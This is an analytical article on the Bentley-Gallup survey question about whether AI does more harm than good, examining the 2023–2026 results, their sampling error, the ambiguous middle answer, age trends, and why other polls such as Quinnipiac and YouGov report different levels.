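# The Bentley-Gallup survey question on whether AI does more harm than good

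## What the survey asks and whom it asks

The Bentley-Gallup Business in Society survey asks Americans each year, among other things, whether artificial intelligence (AI) does more harm than good. The share of respondents who say that it does, called the "harm share" here, was 40% in 2023. It fell to 31% in 2024, stayed there in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, when Gallup published *Americans Cool Toward AI*.

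The survey is run by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts. The first wave (a wave is one year's round of a repeated survey) took place in June 2022, when Bentley still called the project "Force for Good". In AACSB's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, an article from an accrediting body for business schools, Bentley said it aimed to understand people's attitudes toward businesses better and to explore the influence of business in society. Neither aim concerned AI. The AI questions were added in the second wave, which Gallup (2023) described as a chance to cover new issues that businesses were facing. The question has therefore appeared in four of the survey's five waves.

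| Wave | Dates | Adults surveyed | More harm than good | Equal amounts of harm and good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8–15 | 5,458 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 2024 | April 29–May 6 | 5,835 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | May 5–12 | 3,007 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2026 | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |

### Who answers

Respondents fill in a web questionnaire. All belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people that Gallup began recruiting in 2004. People cannot volunteer for the panel. Gallup invites them by dialing landline and cellphone numbers at random or by writing to randomly selected addresses. Those who join by mail need a single-use ID. Gallup (2022) credits the random selection with keeping out bots and professional survey-takers.

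Because Gallup recruits at random, it can calculate each household's chance of being invited, which makes this a probability-based panel. Opt-in panels are cheaper. Their members sign up themselves, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and pollsters then draw and weight samples from them. Gallup uses opt-in samples for some of its work, but notes that nobody knows a given person's chance of ending up in such a panel, which the ordinary formula for sampling error requires.

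Gallup invites people to join its panel at random, but those who answer its surveys are not a fully random sample. Gallup says it typically recruits about 10% of the people it invites. When it sends members a 15-minute survey and leaves it open for a week, about 40% respond. At those rates, roughly 4% of the people originally invited would answer, before accounting for members who later drop out. Members under 30 and those with no more than a high school education drop out more often than others.

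Gallup corrects for this with weights. Each respondent starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. Gallup then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. If too few young men answer, each young man who answered counts for more. This works as long as the young men who answered think like the ones who didn't. Demographic weights can't correct the results if people who agree to join a survey panel feel differently about technology than others of the same age and schooling.

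According to Gallup, only about 80,000 of the panel's members can take a web survey; it reaches the others by mail or phone. The Business in Society reports describe web studies, which exclude those other members. In its 2022 notes on the panel, Gallup warned that covering people who are offline matters most when the topic may be related to internet use, and opinion about AI is a fairly obvious example. It is hard to say how much this exclusion affects the share of respondents who say AI does more harm than good. Since the waves are all web-only, it should distort the share in each wave more than the changes between waves.

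Chance in who lands in the sample is easier to put a number on. The margin of sampling error is the range around a percentage that allows for this chance. At 95% confidence, the level Gallup uses, about 95 of every 100 samples drawn in the same way would give a range that takes in the true figure, if chance were the only source of error. For a percentage $p$ (written as a fraction) from $n$ respondents, the margin is approximately

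$$1.96\sqrt{d \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample. The more unequal the weights, the larger $d$ tends to be, because a few respondents with heavy weights then carry much of the result.

With 3,007 respondents and no design effect, the 2025 wave would have a margin of 1.8 percentage points for answers near 50%. Gallup (2025) published a margin of 2.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.5. The wave therefore estimates percentages about as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,200 people would. The number of respondents is a poor guide to a wave's precision. The 2024 wave had more respondents than the 2023 wave but a wider margin (2.1 points against 1.8), because its implied design effect was about 2.7, compared with about 1.8 in 2023.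 Margins also shrink a little as a percentage moves away from 50%, so the margin for the 31% who said in 2025 that AI does more harm than good is about 2.6 points, giving a range from roughly 28% to 34%.

### What "more harm" means

The survey asks, "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and respondents choose one of three answers, that AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. Gallup (2024) printed these opening words above the results for 2023 and 2024, and its report a year later printed them above the results for 2023 through 2025. For 2026, Gallup gives the same three answers and compares the result directly with 2023 and 2025, which suggests that it did not change the question.

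Someone who picks "more harm than good" judges that AI's harm outweighs its good, but the answer doesn't show how large either is. A person who finds AI mildly annoying and useless gives the same answer as a person who expects it to wreck the labor market. Giving this answer also doesn't commit a respondent to any policy.

Saying that AI does more harm than good is also a stronger claim than saying that one is worried about it. In the 2024 wave, 85% of respondents were somewhat or extremely concerned about the use of AI in hiring decisions, and 83% about its use in driving vehicles, while 31% said that AI does more harm than good. So at least 54% were concerned about AI in hiring but did not say that AI does more harm than good. Quoting the harm share as the share of Americans who worry about AI therefore greatly understates the worry.

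The answers line up with other opinions about AI as expected. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 88% of respondents who saw more harm than good expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, against 59% of those who saw more good than harm. In the first group, 55% trusted businesses "not at all" to use AI responsibly, compared with 16% in the second. These gaps are decent evidence that the question measures a real attitude. Still, most of those who saw more good than harm expected job losses, and presumably thought other benefits outweighed them.

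Respondents decide for themselves which harms to weigh against which benefits, because the question leaves three things open. The first is the time frame. "Does" is in the present tense, but people also use the present tense for general tendencies, so a respondent may well count harms that have not happened yet. The second is who is helped or harmed, which could be the respondent, workers, the country or humanity. The third is the kind of AI. One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car or a program that screens job applicants.

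Other questions in the same survey are much more specific. The jobs question refers to the total number of jobs in the United States over the next 10 years, and the trust question refers to businesses and to responsible use. Only the harm question leaves nearly all such details to the respondent, and readers of the results also fill them in. Bentley University's *In the News*, a list of press coverage, describes a Forbes article as reporting that nine percent of Americans believe AI "will do" more good than harm, which is a forecast that Gallup did not ask for.

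The survey's focus on business may affect how respondents interpret "artificial intelligence." Sample questions in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) include whether companies have raised prices more than they needed to, how people feel about AI-made advertisements, and whether business should take a stance on current events. Gallup (2026) describes the whole survey as a study of how Americans view the role of business in society. In this context, a respondent could easily take the term to mean what companies do with AI, and think of layoffs sooner than of medical research. That is a guess, and testing it would take an experiment in which some respondents got the AI question alone.

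Gallup has not been consistent about whether the question concerns AI in business or AI overall. In 2023 it discussed the result under a heading about AI's "benefit to society", but in a chapter on the use of AI in business. *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's article on the 2024 wave, introduced the result with the remark that Americans see few upsides to using AI in business. The 2025 report treated the question as one about AI overall, separate from how businesses use it. In 2026 Gallup wrote of benefits and risks "to society in general". The broad reading fits the wording better, since the question does not contain the word "business".

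### What the middle option holds

The most common answer is "equal amounts of harm and good," which at least half of respondents have chosen in every wave. This middle option is the hardest of the three answers to interpret.

One person might think that AI is speeding up the search for new drugs but also making fraud far easier, and that the benefits and harms are both very large, without being able to say which is larger. Another might think that AI is mostly hype and does little harm or good. A third might think that today's systems are harmless but that those of the 2030s may be dangerous.

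Ana and Ben will probably both choose the middle option. Chloe's answer depends on whether she takes "does" to include the future. If she considers only the present, she may see no harm and not much good, and call that equal. If she includes the future, she may decide that later danger balances present usefulness and choose the middle option again, or decide that the danger outweighs the usefulness and answer "more harm". All three can end up in the same 52%, although Ana thinks AI is enormously important, Ben sees almost no harm or good in it, and Chloe's opinion is mainly about something that does not exist yet. Chloe can also move from the middle option to "more harm" without changing any of her beliefs about AI, just by giving the future more thought than she did last year.

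A fourth group, people with no opinion, may also choose the middle answer. The three published answers sum to exactly 100% in each wave, and Gallup shows no "don't know". Gallup may not offer that option, or it may drop those responses before calculating the percentages. Either way, a respondent who has no opinion but wants to give one of the three answers will find the middle one the least committal.

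Unsure respondents probably don't account for most of the 57% who chose the middle option on AI in 2025. The same survey asked whether increased tariffs do more harm than good, and for that question Gallup did report how many were unsure. On tariffs, 53% of respondents said more harm, 22% said more good, 16% said an equal mix, and 9% were not sure. The last two groups together make up 25%, less than half the share who chose the middle option on AI. Respondents evidently don't choose the middle option whenever Gallup offers one. The comparison is imperfect because Gallup began the tariff question by explaining what a tariff is, and because tariffs were a current partisan dispute on which many people had already picked a side.

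The 2024 wave also suggests that the middle option is not chosen mainly by people who know nothing about AI. Among respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI, 31% said it does more harm than good and 22% said it does more good than harm. That leaves about 47% for the middle option, compared with 56% of all respondents. If people chose the middle mainly because they knew nothing about AI, the difference should have been much larger. The 47% is a rough figure, because people tend to overrate their own knowledge and only 9% of the sample put themselves in this group.

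Gallup has also changed how it describes the middle option. In 2024 it wrote that the majority believe AI has "a net neutral effect", which fits both Ana and Ben. In 2025 it contrasted the middle group with people who have "strong opinions". That is wrong about Ana, and it goes beyond the data because Gallup asked which way people lean, not how firmly. In 2026 it introduced the results by noting that many Americans recognize both benefits and risks, which describes Ana but not Ben.

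The survey is most often summarized as showing that Americans think AI does more harm than good. Gallup's 2025 report used the heading "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good," but the text below it limited the claim to people whose opinions are not neutral. With that limit, the summary is fair. In every survey, people who see more harm far outnumber those who see more good. They made up 72% of those who took a side in 2025 and 81% in 2026, when 48% of all respondents took a side and 39% saw more harm.

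The same sentence is false when applied to all respondents, since 61% in 2026 and 69% in 2025 did not say that AI does more harm than good. The middle group is so large that adding it to either side produced a majority in 2026, when 91% of respondents thought AI does at least as much harm as good and 61% thought it does at least as much good as harm. In its 2023 report, Gallup combined "more good" with "equal amounts" and concluded that Black and Asian Americans had a more positive view of AI than others. Semafor avoided the problem in its coverage of the 2026 wave by reporting that nearly four in 10 US adults believe that AI does more harm than good.

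## How the share changed from 2023 to 2026

The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell nine points between the 2023 and 2024 waves and rose eight points between 2025 and 2026. Sampling error can't plausibly explain either change, but it can easily explain the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026, so national opinion on this question is about where it was when Gallup first asked.

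### Which changes exceed sampling error

A comparison of two waves contains the sampling error of both. If the waves consist of different people, the two errors are independent and will sometimes partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is smaller than the two margins added together. For margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ it is

$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

Gallup published margins of error of 1.8 points for 2023 and 2.1 points for 2024, which give a margin of about 2.8 points for the change between the two years (the square root of 1.8² + 2.1²). The share saying AI does more harm than good fell by nine points, more than three times that margin. If opinion had stayed the same, a gap this wide would appear in far fewer than one in a million pairs of surveys.

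The 2026 margin of error in the table below is an estimate. A simple random sample of 3,270 respondents would have a margin of 1.7 points, and a design effect like the one in 2025 would raise that to about 2.7.

| Wave | Adults surveyed | Margin near 50% | Implied design effect | Simple random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 1.8 | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 2.7 | about 2,200 |
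| 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 2.5 | about 1,200 |
| 2026 | 3,270 | ±2.7 (estimate) | 2.5 (assumed) | about 1,300 |

Weighting reduced the effective sample size by well over half in the 2024 wave and by a bit less than half in the 2023 wave. The later waves are even less precise. A change of three points was large enough to distinguish from sampling error between 2023 and 2024, but between 2025 and 2026 it took about four.

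| Comparison | More harm | Equal amounts | More good | Margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | −9 | +6 | +3 | 2.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 2025 to 2026 | +8 | −5 | −3 | 3.9 |
| 2023 to 2026 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 3.2 |

The eight-point rise in 2026 is about twice its margin of error. This conclusion hardly depends on the estimated margin for the 2026 survey. That margin would have to be about 7.5 points for the rise to fall within error, which would require a design effect of 19.

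The survey found no change in the harm share from 2024 to 2025, but with a margin of error of 3.5 points, the true share could have risen or fallen by three points undetected. The data for 2023 and 2026 are likewise consistent with anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about two. Gallup also rounds its percentages, which can change any difference by up to a point.

These margins are for answers near 50%. They are smaller for the share who see more good than harm, which is close to 10%. For that share, the margin is about 1.7 points for the first comparison and 2.4 for 2025 to 2026. The three-point rise in 2024 therefore looks real. The three-point fall in 2026 is probably real too, although before rounding it could be just over two points, which is below the 2.4-point margin.

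The 2026 rise nearly reversed the 2024 fall. In 2024 "more harm" fell nine points, while the middle option gained six and "more good" gained three. In 2026 "more harm" rose eight points, while the middle option lost five and "more good" lost three. These are net changes, and few people need to have switched directly between "more good" and "more harm" to produce them. Some may have moved from "more good" to the middle while others moved from the middle to "more harm".

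### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the waves as separate groups of people, but every wave was drawn from the same standing panel, so some members may have answered in more than one. People who answer twice tend to give similar answers, so any overlap would make the estimated difference between waves more precise than the formula implies.

Overlap between the yearly samples probably has little effect on the margins of error. If Gallup draws each sample afresh from the roughly 80,000 members who can take web surveys, and 40% respond, about 770 people would have been invited in both 2025 and 2026. About 300 of them would have answered both times if the same members always respond, and about 120 if response is random. Even 300 repeat respondents would only reduce the margin of error for the change from 2025 to 2026 from 3.9 points to about 3.7. The overlap could be much larger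 if Gallup deliberately goes back to earlier respondents, but that would strengthen the case that the big changes are real.

Repeated surveying can also change the people surveyed, which margins of error don't account for. A panel member who was asked last May whether AI does more harm than good may have followed news about AI more closely since.

It also doesn't cover the rest of the questionnaire, which changed from year to year. Gallup published ratings of how well AI performs tasks compared with a person for 2023 and 2026, and levels of concern about particular uses of AI for 2024 and 2025. The two years with published comparisons are also the two with a high harm share. If the comparison questions came shortly before the one on harm and good, they may have made some respondents think of AI replacing people. The match is probably a coincidence, and the comparison questions can't fully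 explain the results, because young adults gave very different answers in 2023 and 2026.

### The age pattern reversed

The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, a very different pattern from the national series.

Adults under 30 are roughly a fifth of all US adults, so the 2025 figure for adults 30 and older was (31 − 0.2 × 36) / 0.8, or about 30%.

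| Harm share | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Ages 30 and over (derived) | about 43% | about 32% | about 30% | about 37% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |

In 2023, young adults were much less likely than older adults to say AI does more harm than good. The gap was widest with those aged 45 to 59, 47% of whom said so. A year later that share had fallen to 34%, and Gallup found drops of at least seven points in every age group over 30. The share barely changed among adults under 30, so older adults accounted for almost all of the nine-point national drop.

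Between 2024 and 2025, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good rose by nine points, while the share of older adults who said so fell by about two. Because there are four times as many older adults, the two changes cancelled out and the national figure stayed at 31%.

By 2025 the harm share tended to decline with age. In both earlier waves, older adults had been more likely than younger ones to see more harm than good. Gallup wrote that adults over 30 "remain less concerned" than younger ones about AI's impact, but "remain" is wrong for this question because the pattern was new in 2025.

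In 2026 the harm share rose in every age group. It rose most among young adults, by 11 points, and Gallup's summary rightly emphasizes them. But they are a small part of the population, so they contributed only a little over two of the eight points by which the national share rose. They contributed more over the two years from 2024 to 2026, when their harm share rose by 20 points and accounted for about half of the national increase.

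Changes within a single age group are less certain because, as Gallup warns, margins of error are larger for subsamples. If a fifth of respondents were under 30 and their weights were as uneven as everyone else's, the margin for that group would be about 4 points in 2023, 5 in 2024 and 6 in each of the later waves. The margin for a change would then be nearly 8 points for 2024 to 2025 and nearly 9 for 2025 to 2026, slightly less than the group's rises of 9 and 11 points. If young people made up a smaller share of respondents, as seems likely given how often they leave the panel, the 9-point rise could fall within the margin of error. The group's 20-point rise over two years exceeds the margin on any reasonable assumption, as does the 13-point fall in 2024 among those aged 45 to 59.

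Most of the increase among 18-to-29-year-olds must have come from people who were already in the group and changed their answer. Turnover could account for some of it, since three of the group's twelve birth years aged out between 2023 and 2026 and three new ones came in. But if the remaining three-quarters had stayed at 30%, about 98% of the newcomers would have had to answer "more harm" to bring the group to 47%.

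The age gap reversed between 2023 and 2026, although the totals for the two years are similar. The share among young adults was about 12 points lower than among everyone else in 2023 and about 10 points higher in 2026. The share among older adults is still five or six points below its 2023 level, while the share among young adults is 17 points above.

### Whether attitudes improved for two years

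Gallup described the 2026 results as a cooling "after two years of improving attitudes toward AI". Bentley University used nearly the same words on its summary page, and Semafor opened its story with them. The description is accurate for some of the survey's questions but not for others.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
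| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The phrase fits the trust question, because trust rose in both years. The two-point rise in 2024 is within sampling error, but another answer to the same question supports it. The share who trust businesses "not at all" fell from 38% to 33% in 2024 and to 28% in 2025, and both drops exceed their margins of error. The main change in 2024 was that some people moved from no trust to not much, which does not show up in the combined figure for "some" and "a lot".

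In the body of its article, Gallup used "two years of gradual improvement" only for trust. The conclusion applied the description more broadly, and that version spread. It doesn't fit the harm share, which improved in one year and then stayed flat, or the jobs question, where the only change before 2026 was a two-point dip, well within the margin of error.

Whether Americans were more negative about AI in 2026 than in 2023 also depends on which of the three questions is used. The share saying AI does more harm than good was back at about its 2023 level. Trust had fallen four points in a year but was still six points higher than in 2023. The share expecting job losses was the highest of the four waves and four points above 2023, a rise slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

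Trust in how businesses use AI partly reflects people's opinion of businesses in general. In the 2026 wave, Gallup found that the share who see businesses as a positive force in people's lives fell from 65% to 61%, the same four-point drop as in trust in businesses' use of AI. Some of the lost trust may therefore have little to do with AI. This explanation fits the previous year less well, because trust in businesses' use of AI rose eight points that year while the general view of businesses improved by only two.

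Trust again changed most among young adults. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of them with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup also noted a fall from 41% to 35% among Republicans, but six points is probably within the margin of error for a group of that size.

In 2026, 75% of young adults expected AI to lead to job losses, up from 62% a year earlier, and the share expecting it to create jobs on balance fell from 14% to 5%. Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems, suggested on Bentley University's page that students and young professionals fear companies will use AI instead of people, and that young people also care more about the environmental impact of data centers. Fear for jobs could plausibly explain why the share of young adults who say AI does more harm than good rose in 2026.

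Worry about jobs does not explain the rise in 2025 well. That year young adults were the group most likely to say that AI does more harm than good, but also the most likely to expect it to create jobs. The share of them expecting job losses was, if anything, slightly lower than in 2023, when Gallup put it at 66%. Something other than jobs must have started the shift, perhaps the environmental worry Marabelli mentions. It could also have been AI in schools, but that seems doubtful because only 56% of young adults in 2025 were concerned about AI helping students with homework, fewer than in any older group.

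### Whether familiarity reduces the harm share

In a press release on the survey's first AI results, Bentley-Gallup (2023) suggested that a "knowledge deficit" might explain why Americans had so little confidence in AI at certain tasks and so little trust in businesses to use it responsibly. This is close to the common view that people fear AI because they don't know it, and will relax as they get used to it.

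Gallup reported that in the 2024 wave, people who said they knew more about AI were generally less likely to express concern about its effects. Gallup thought companies might do more good by being open about how they use AI than by educating the public.

People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI were more likely than adults as a whole to say it does more good than harm, but they were no less likely to say it does more harm than good.

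By 2026, the share of adults who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% to 70% in two years, more than sampling error would explain. The share who said AI does more harm than good had also risen, from 31% to 39%. Gallup found both increases in every age group. If familiarity were the main influence on opinion, the harm share should have fallen.

Growth in the number of people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI should have lowered the harm share only slightly. Suppose the share is 20 points lower in that group, which is a generous assumption. Moving six in every hundred adults into the group would then lower the national figure by 0.06 × 20, or 1.2 points. Knowledgeable people could therefore still be less worried than others, with a larger change that affected everyone hiding the effect of their growing numbers. But the 2026 result weakens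 the forecast that opinion will improve as people get to know AI, because an effect of about one point can't be relied on when other factors move the figure by eight or nine.

The age pattern also fits poorly with the familiarity account. In 2024, people aged 60 and over rated their knowledge of AI much lower than younger people did. In 2025, the harm share tended to decrease with age. If unfamiliarity were the main source of disapproval, one would expect the opposite, although older people differ from younger ones in many other ways.

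Familiarity with AI and negative sentiment toward it rose together nationally, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, or even that both changes happened among the same people. The people who learned about AI between 2024 and 2026 may have come to like it more while others came to like it less. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, suggests that learning about AI made people dislike it, but the summary correctly states only that growing familiarity was "coinciding with" more negative sentiment.

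Even if the extra six in every hundred adults who now consider themselves knowledgeable about AI had all switched to "more harm" as they learned about it, they would account for only six of the eight points. The other two would have to come from people who already considered themselves knowledgeable or from people who still don't.

Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure. News stories about layoffs and data centers may make people feel better informed and also more hostile to AI. People could also be reading up on AI because it already frightens them.

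The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good was practically the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though their view of AI's abilities improved. The share who think it drives worse than a person fell by seven points, and the shares who think it gives worse financial and medical advice fell by six and five points. Gallup found that most of these people now rate AI as about equal to a person, and few call it better. Thinking that AI has become more capable evidently doesn't make people think it does more good, and it could easily do the reverse for someone worried about their job.

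If enough panel members answered in both 2024 and 2026, Gallup could check whether those whose self-rated knowledge increased were more or less likely than the others to move toward "more harm". This would be a better test than any of these comparisons. Separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of the news it came from would still require an experiment that gave randomly chosen respondents information about AI before asking the question.

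## Why other polls report different levels

In May 2026, Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. In March, Quinnipiac University had found that 55% thought it would. Both polls used random samples, and opinion is unlikely to have moved 16 points in two months. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that Quinnipiac, unlike Gallup, offers no middle option.

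### Gallup's question and Quinnipiac's

Quinnipiac asks people whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life". In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% said more harm than good. Reports with the same title put that share at 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and 53% in September.

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion | "More harm" among those taking a side |
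|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |

The 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm is well outside sampling error, since the margin for the change is about 4.5 points when both years' margins allow for weighting. Quinnipiac's published margin for March 2026 (3.3 points) includes that allowance, but the one for 2025 (2.5 points) does not. The share expecting more good fell by only four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the rise may have come from people who had no view a year earlier. Question order may also have contributed a little, because in 2026, unlike in 2025, interviewers asked people how excited and how concerned they were about AI before asking about harm and good.

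The two pollsters' questions differ in several ways at once:

| | Gallup | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Object (what AI helps or harms) | Not stated | "Your day-to-day life" |
| Tense | "Does" | "Will do" |
| Middle option | Equal amounts of harm and good | None |
| No opinion | None reported | 11% to 18% |
| Interview mode | Web questionnaire | Telephone, with a live interviewer |

### Where the middle group would have to go

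In Gallup's survey, 39% said AI does more harm than good, 52% said it does equal amounts of each, and 9% said it does more good than harm. If Gallup's middle option alone explained the difference from Quinnipiac's March result, that 52% would have to split into 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion.

People who answer "equal" would then lean toward AI, with about six in ten of those who picked a side when pressed saying that it does more good. By contrast, 81% of the people who take a side unprompted in Gallup's survey say "more harm". In Quinnipiac's poll, 62% of those who take a side say this, which is what one would get by combining Gallup's mostly critical side-takers with a mildly favorable middle group. The 2025 polls give a similar picture, in which 13 points of Gallup's middle group would move to "more harm", 26 to "more good" and 18 to no opinion.

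If this were right, most of AI's critics would say so when asked Gallup's question, while most of its supporters would choose the middle option. But the calculation attributes the whole difference between the polls to the middle option, and a difference in what the questions ask about could reverse the result by itself.

People tend to rate AI more favorably when asked about its effect on them personally than about its effect on society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll that Ipsos conducted in October for ABC and *The Washington Post*. In that poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reported a wider gap from a Fox News poll, where 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day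 life and 37% called it a good thing for society.

If Quinnipiac had asked about society, and this had moved eight points from good to harm, as in the Ipsos poll, its result would have been 63% harm and 26% good. To match that, 24 points of Gallup's middle group would have to choose harm and 17 good, so the group would lean against AI. Which way the middle group leans therefore depends on an adjustment that nobody has measured for these two questions.

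The age pattern also suggests that answers depend on whether a poll asks about society or daily life. In Gallup's 2026 wave, the harm share was about 10 points higher among adults under 30 than among everyone else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked about daily life, it was 55% both in Gen Z (people born from 1997 on) and among all adults. Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option probably doesn't explain the missing gap, because Ipsos found an age gap with almost no room for a middle answer (its two sides add up to 99%). In that poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those 40 and over. Young adults seem to be more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effect on society, but about equally pessimistic about its effect on their own daily lives. The subgroups are small, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that Gallup's respondents are mostly thinking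 of society.

### Why the middle option is still the main suspect

Whether a question asks about the present or the future probably matters less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asks about AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years and offers "equal" as an answer. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 42% expected a negative impact in a survey that ended on March 20, a day after Quinnipiac began calling. Quinnipiac also asked about the future, yet its figure was 13 points higher. Its question was about daily life rather than the country, but that can't easily explain the gap, since a question about the country should draw more criticism.

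That leaves the middle option and the telephone. People may answer a live interviewer differently from a web page, and a telephone poll also reaches people who are offline. A telephone poll from January 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023) offers a rough check. It asked whether AI would do more good than harm to society, more harm than good, or about equal amounts. The result was 41% harm, 46% equal and 9% good, very close to the 40%, 50% and 10% that Gallup got on the web four months later. Monmouth's margin was 5.7 points and its question was hypothetical (what if computer scientists "really were able" to develop AI?), so interview mode could still have a modest effect, but a 16-point effect is hard to believe.

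Only 3% of Monmouth's respondents volunteered that they didn't know, far fewer than in any of Quinnipiac's polls, so some people without an opinion probably choose the middle option.

The harm share on Monmouth's question was 39% when the firm Cambridge Reports asked it in 1987 and 42% when Monmouth asked it in 2015. Compared with those results, the 31% that Gallup found in 2024 and 2025 looks more unusual than the 39% in 2026.

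### A question with five graded answers

In August 2025, the polling company YouGov asked whether the benefits of AI for society outweigh the drawbacks. People could say that one "greatly" or "somewhat" outweighs the other, or answer "about equal" or "don't know". The table compares the results in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Gallup's from May 2025.

| | YouGov, August 2025 | Gallup, May 2025 |
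|---|---|---|
| Negative | 36% (20% greatly, 16% somewhat) | 31% |
| About equal | 20% | 57% |
| Positive | 25% (8% greatly, 17% somewhat) | 12% |
| Don't know | 19% | None reported |

The negative shares are fairly close, and the five-point difference is barely larger than the two margins of error would allow. The polls differ most in the middle, where YouGov's share is 37 points lower than Gallup's. YouGov's share is 5 points higher on the negative side, 13 points higher on the positive side and 19 points higher for "don't know".

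Here too, the people leaving the middle would favor AI on balance, and this question is about society, so the objection to the Quinnipiac comparison doesn't apply. Many mild supporters may well answer "equal" when their only other choice on that side is an unqualified "more good than harm". But YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, whose members may be unusually friendly to technology, and "drawbacks" is a milder word than "harm". I think Gallup's middle group is only somewhat more likely than not to lean positive.

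The "don't know" share depends heavily on the question too. When the same YouGov survey asked how positive or negative people felt about AI, only 3% said "don't know" and 33% said neither. Apparently many people know how they feel about AI but can't say whether its benefits exceed its drawbacks.

### Roser's comparison of five surveys

Although wording affects the results, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five recent surveys compared for the data site Our World in Data. Roser included only surveys based on probability samples. As a warning about opt-in polls, Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel.

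Four of the five surveys appear below, with a dash where the poll reported no middle answer. The fifth, from Pew, asked whether people are more concerned or more excited, and 52% said more concerned while 9% said more excited.

| Survey (2026) | Object | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Not stated | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |
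| Annenberg, June–July | The US | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Own daily life | 55% | – | 34% | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Society | 57% | – | 42% | 58% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all of these polls, but the ratio is more than four to one in Gallup's survey and less than one and a half to one in the Ipsos poll. Such a ratio mostly reflects the answer options respondents were given, so it is a poor measure of how unpopular AI is.

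Roser's title also claims more than the surveys support. Its conclusion holds for the broad questions in Roser's chart but not for some narrower ones. In the same Ipsos poll that Roser used, Americans split 50% to 49% in favor of AI when asked whether it is good for them personally. Annenberg's February–March survey found that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one.

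### A survey in which most people expect a net benefit

The hardest case for Roser's conclusion is a broad question that got the opposite result. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 70% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. Just Capital is a nonprofit that promotes what it considers responsible business. The Harris Poll interviewed 1,000 adults online for the report in April 2026, a few weeks before Gallup's wave.

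Respondents could choose only net positive or net negative. Those who would have told Gallup "equal amounts" had to pick one, so a higher positive share is unsurprising. The five-year horizon may also have led people who dislike today's AI to answer positively because they expect it to improve, although Annenberg asked about the next ten years and found no such optimism.

The sample included only people who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it. 80% of adults qualified, so the pollster screened out the fifth who were probably the most hostile or indifferent to AI.

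Even if everyone the screen excluded had expected a net negative, the figure for all adults would have been 0.8 × 70, or 56%, so the screen can't have created the majority. But it could have created the upward trend that Just Capital reports. In October 2025 the Harris Poll asked 2,052 adults the question without a screen, and 58% chose net positive, according to Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). If one in ten of the people excluded in April 2026 would have said "net positive", the figure for all adults would again have been 58%. Just Capital had warned in a footnote to its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) that the definition of the public had changed after the first wave, but the mid-year report still called the rise "the most consistent positive trend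 in the survey".

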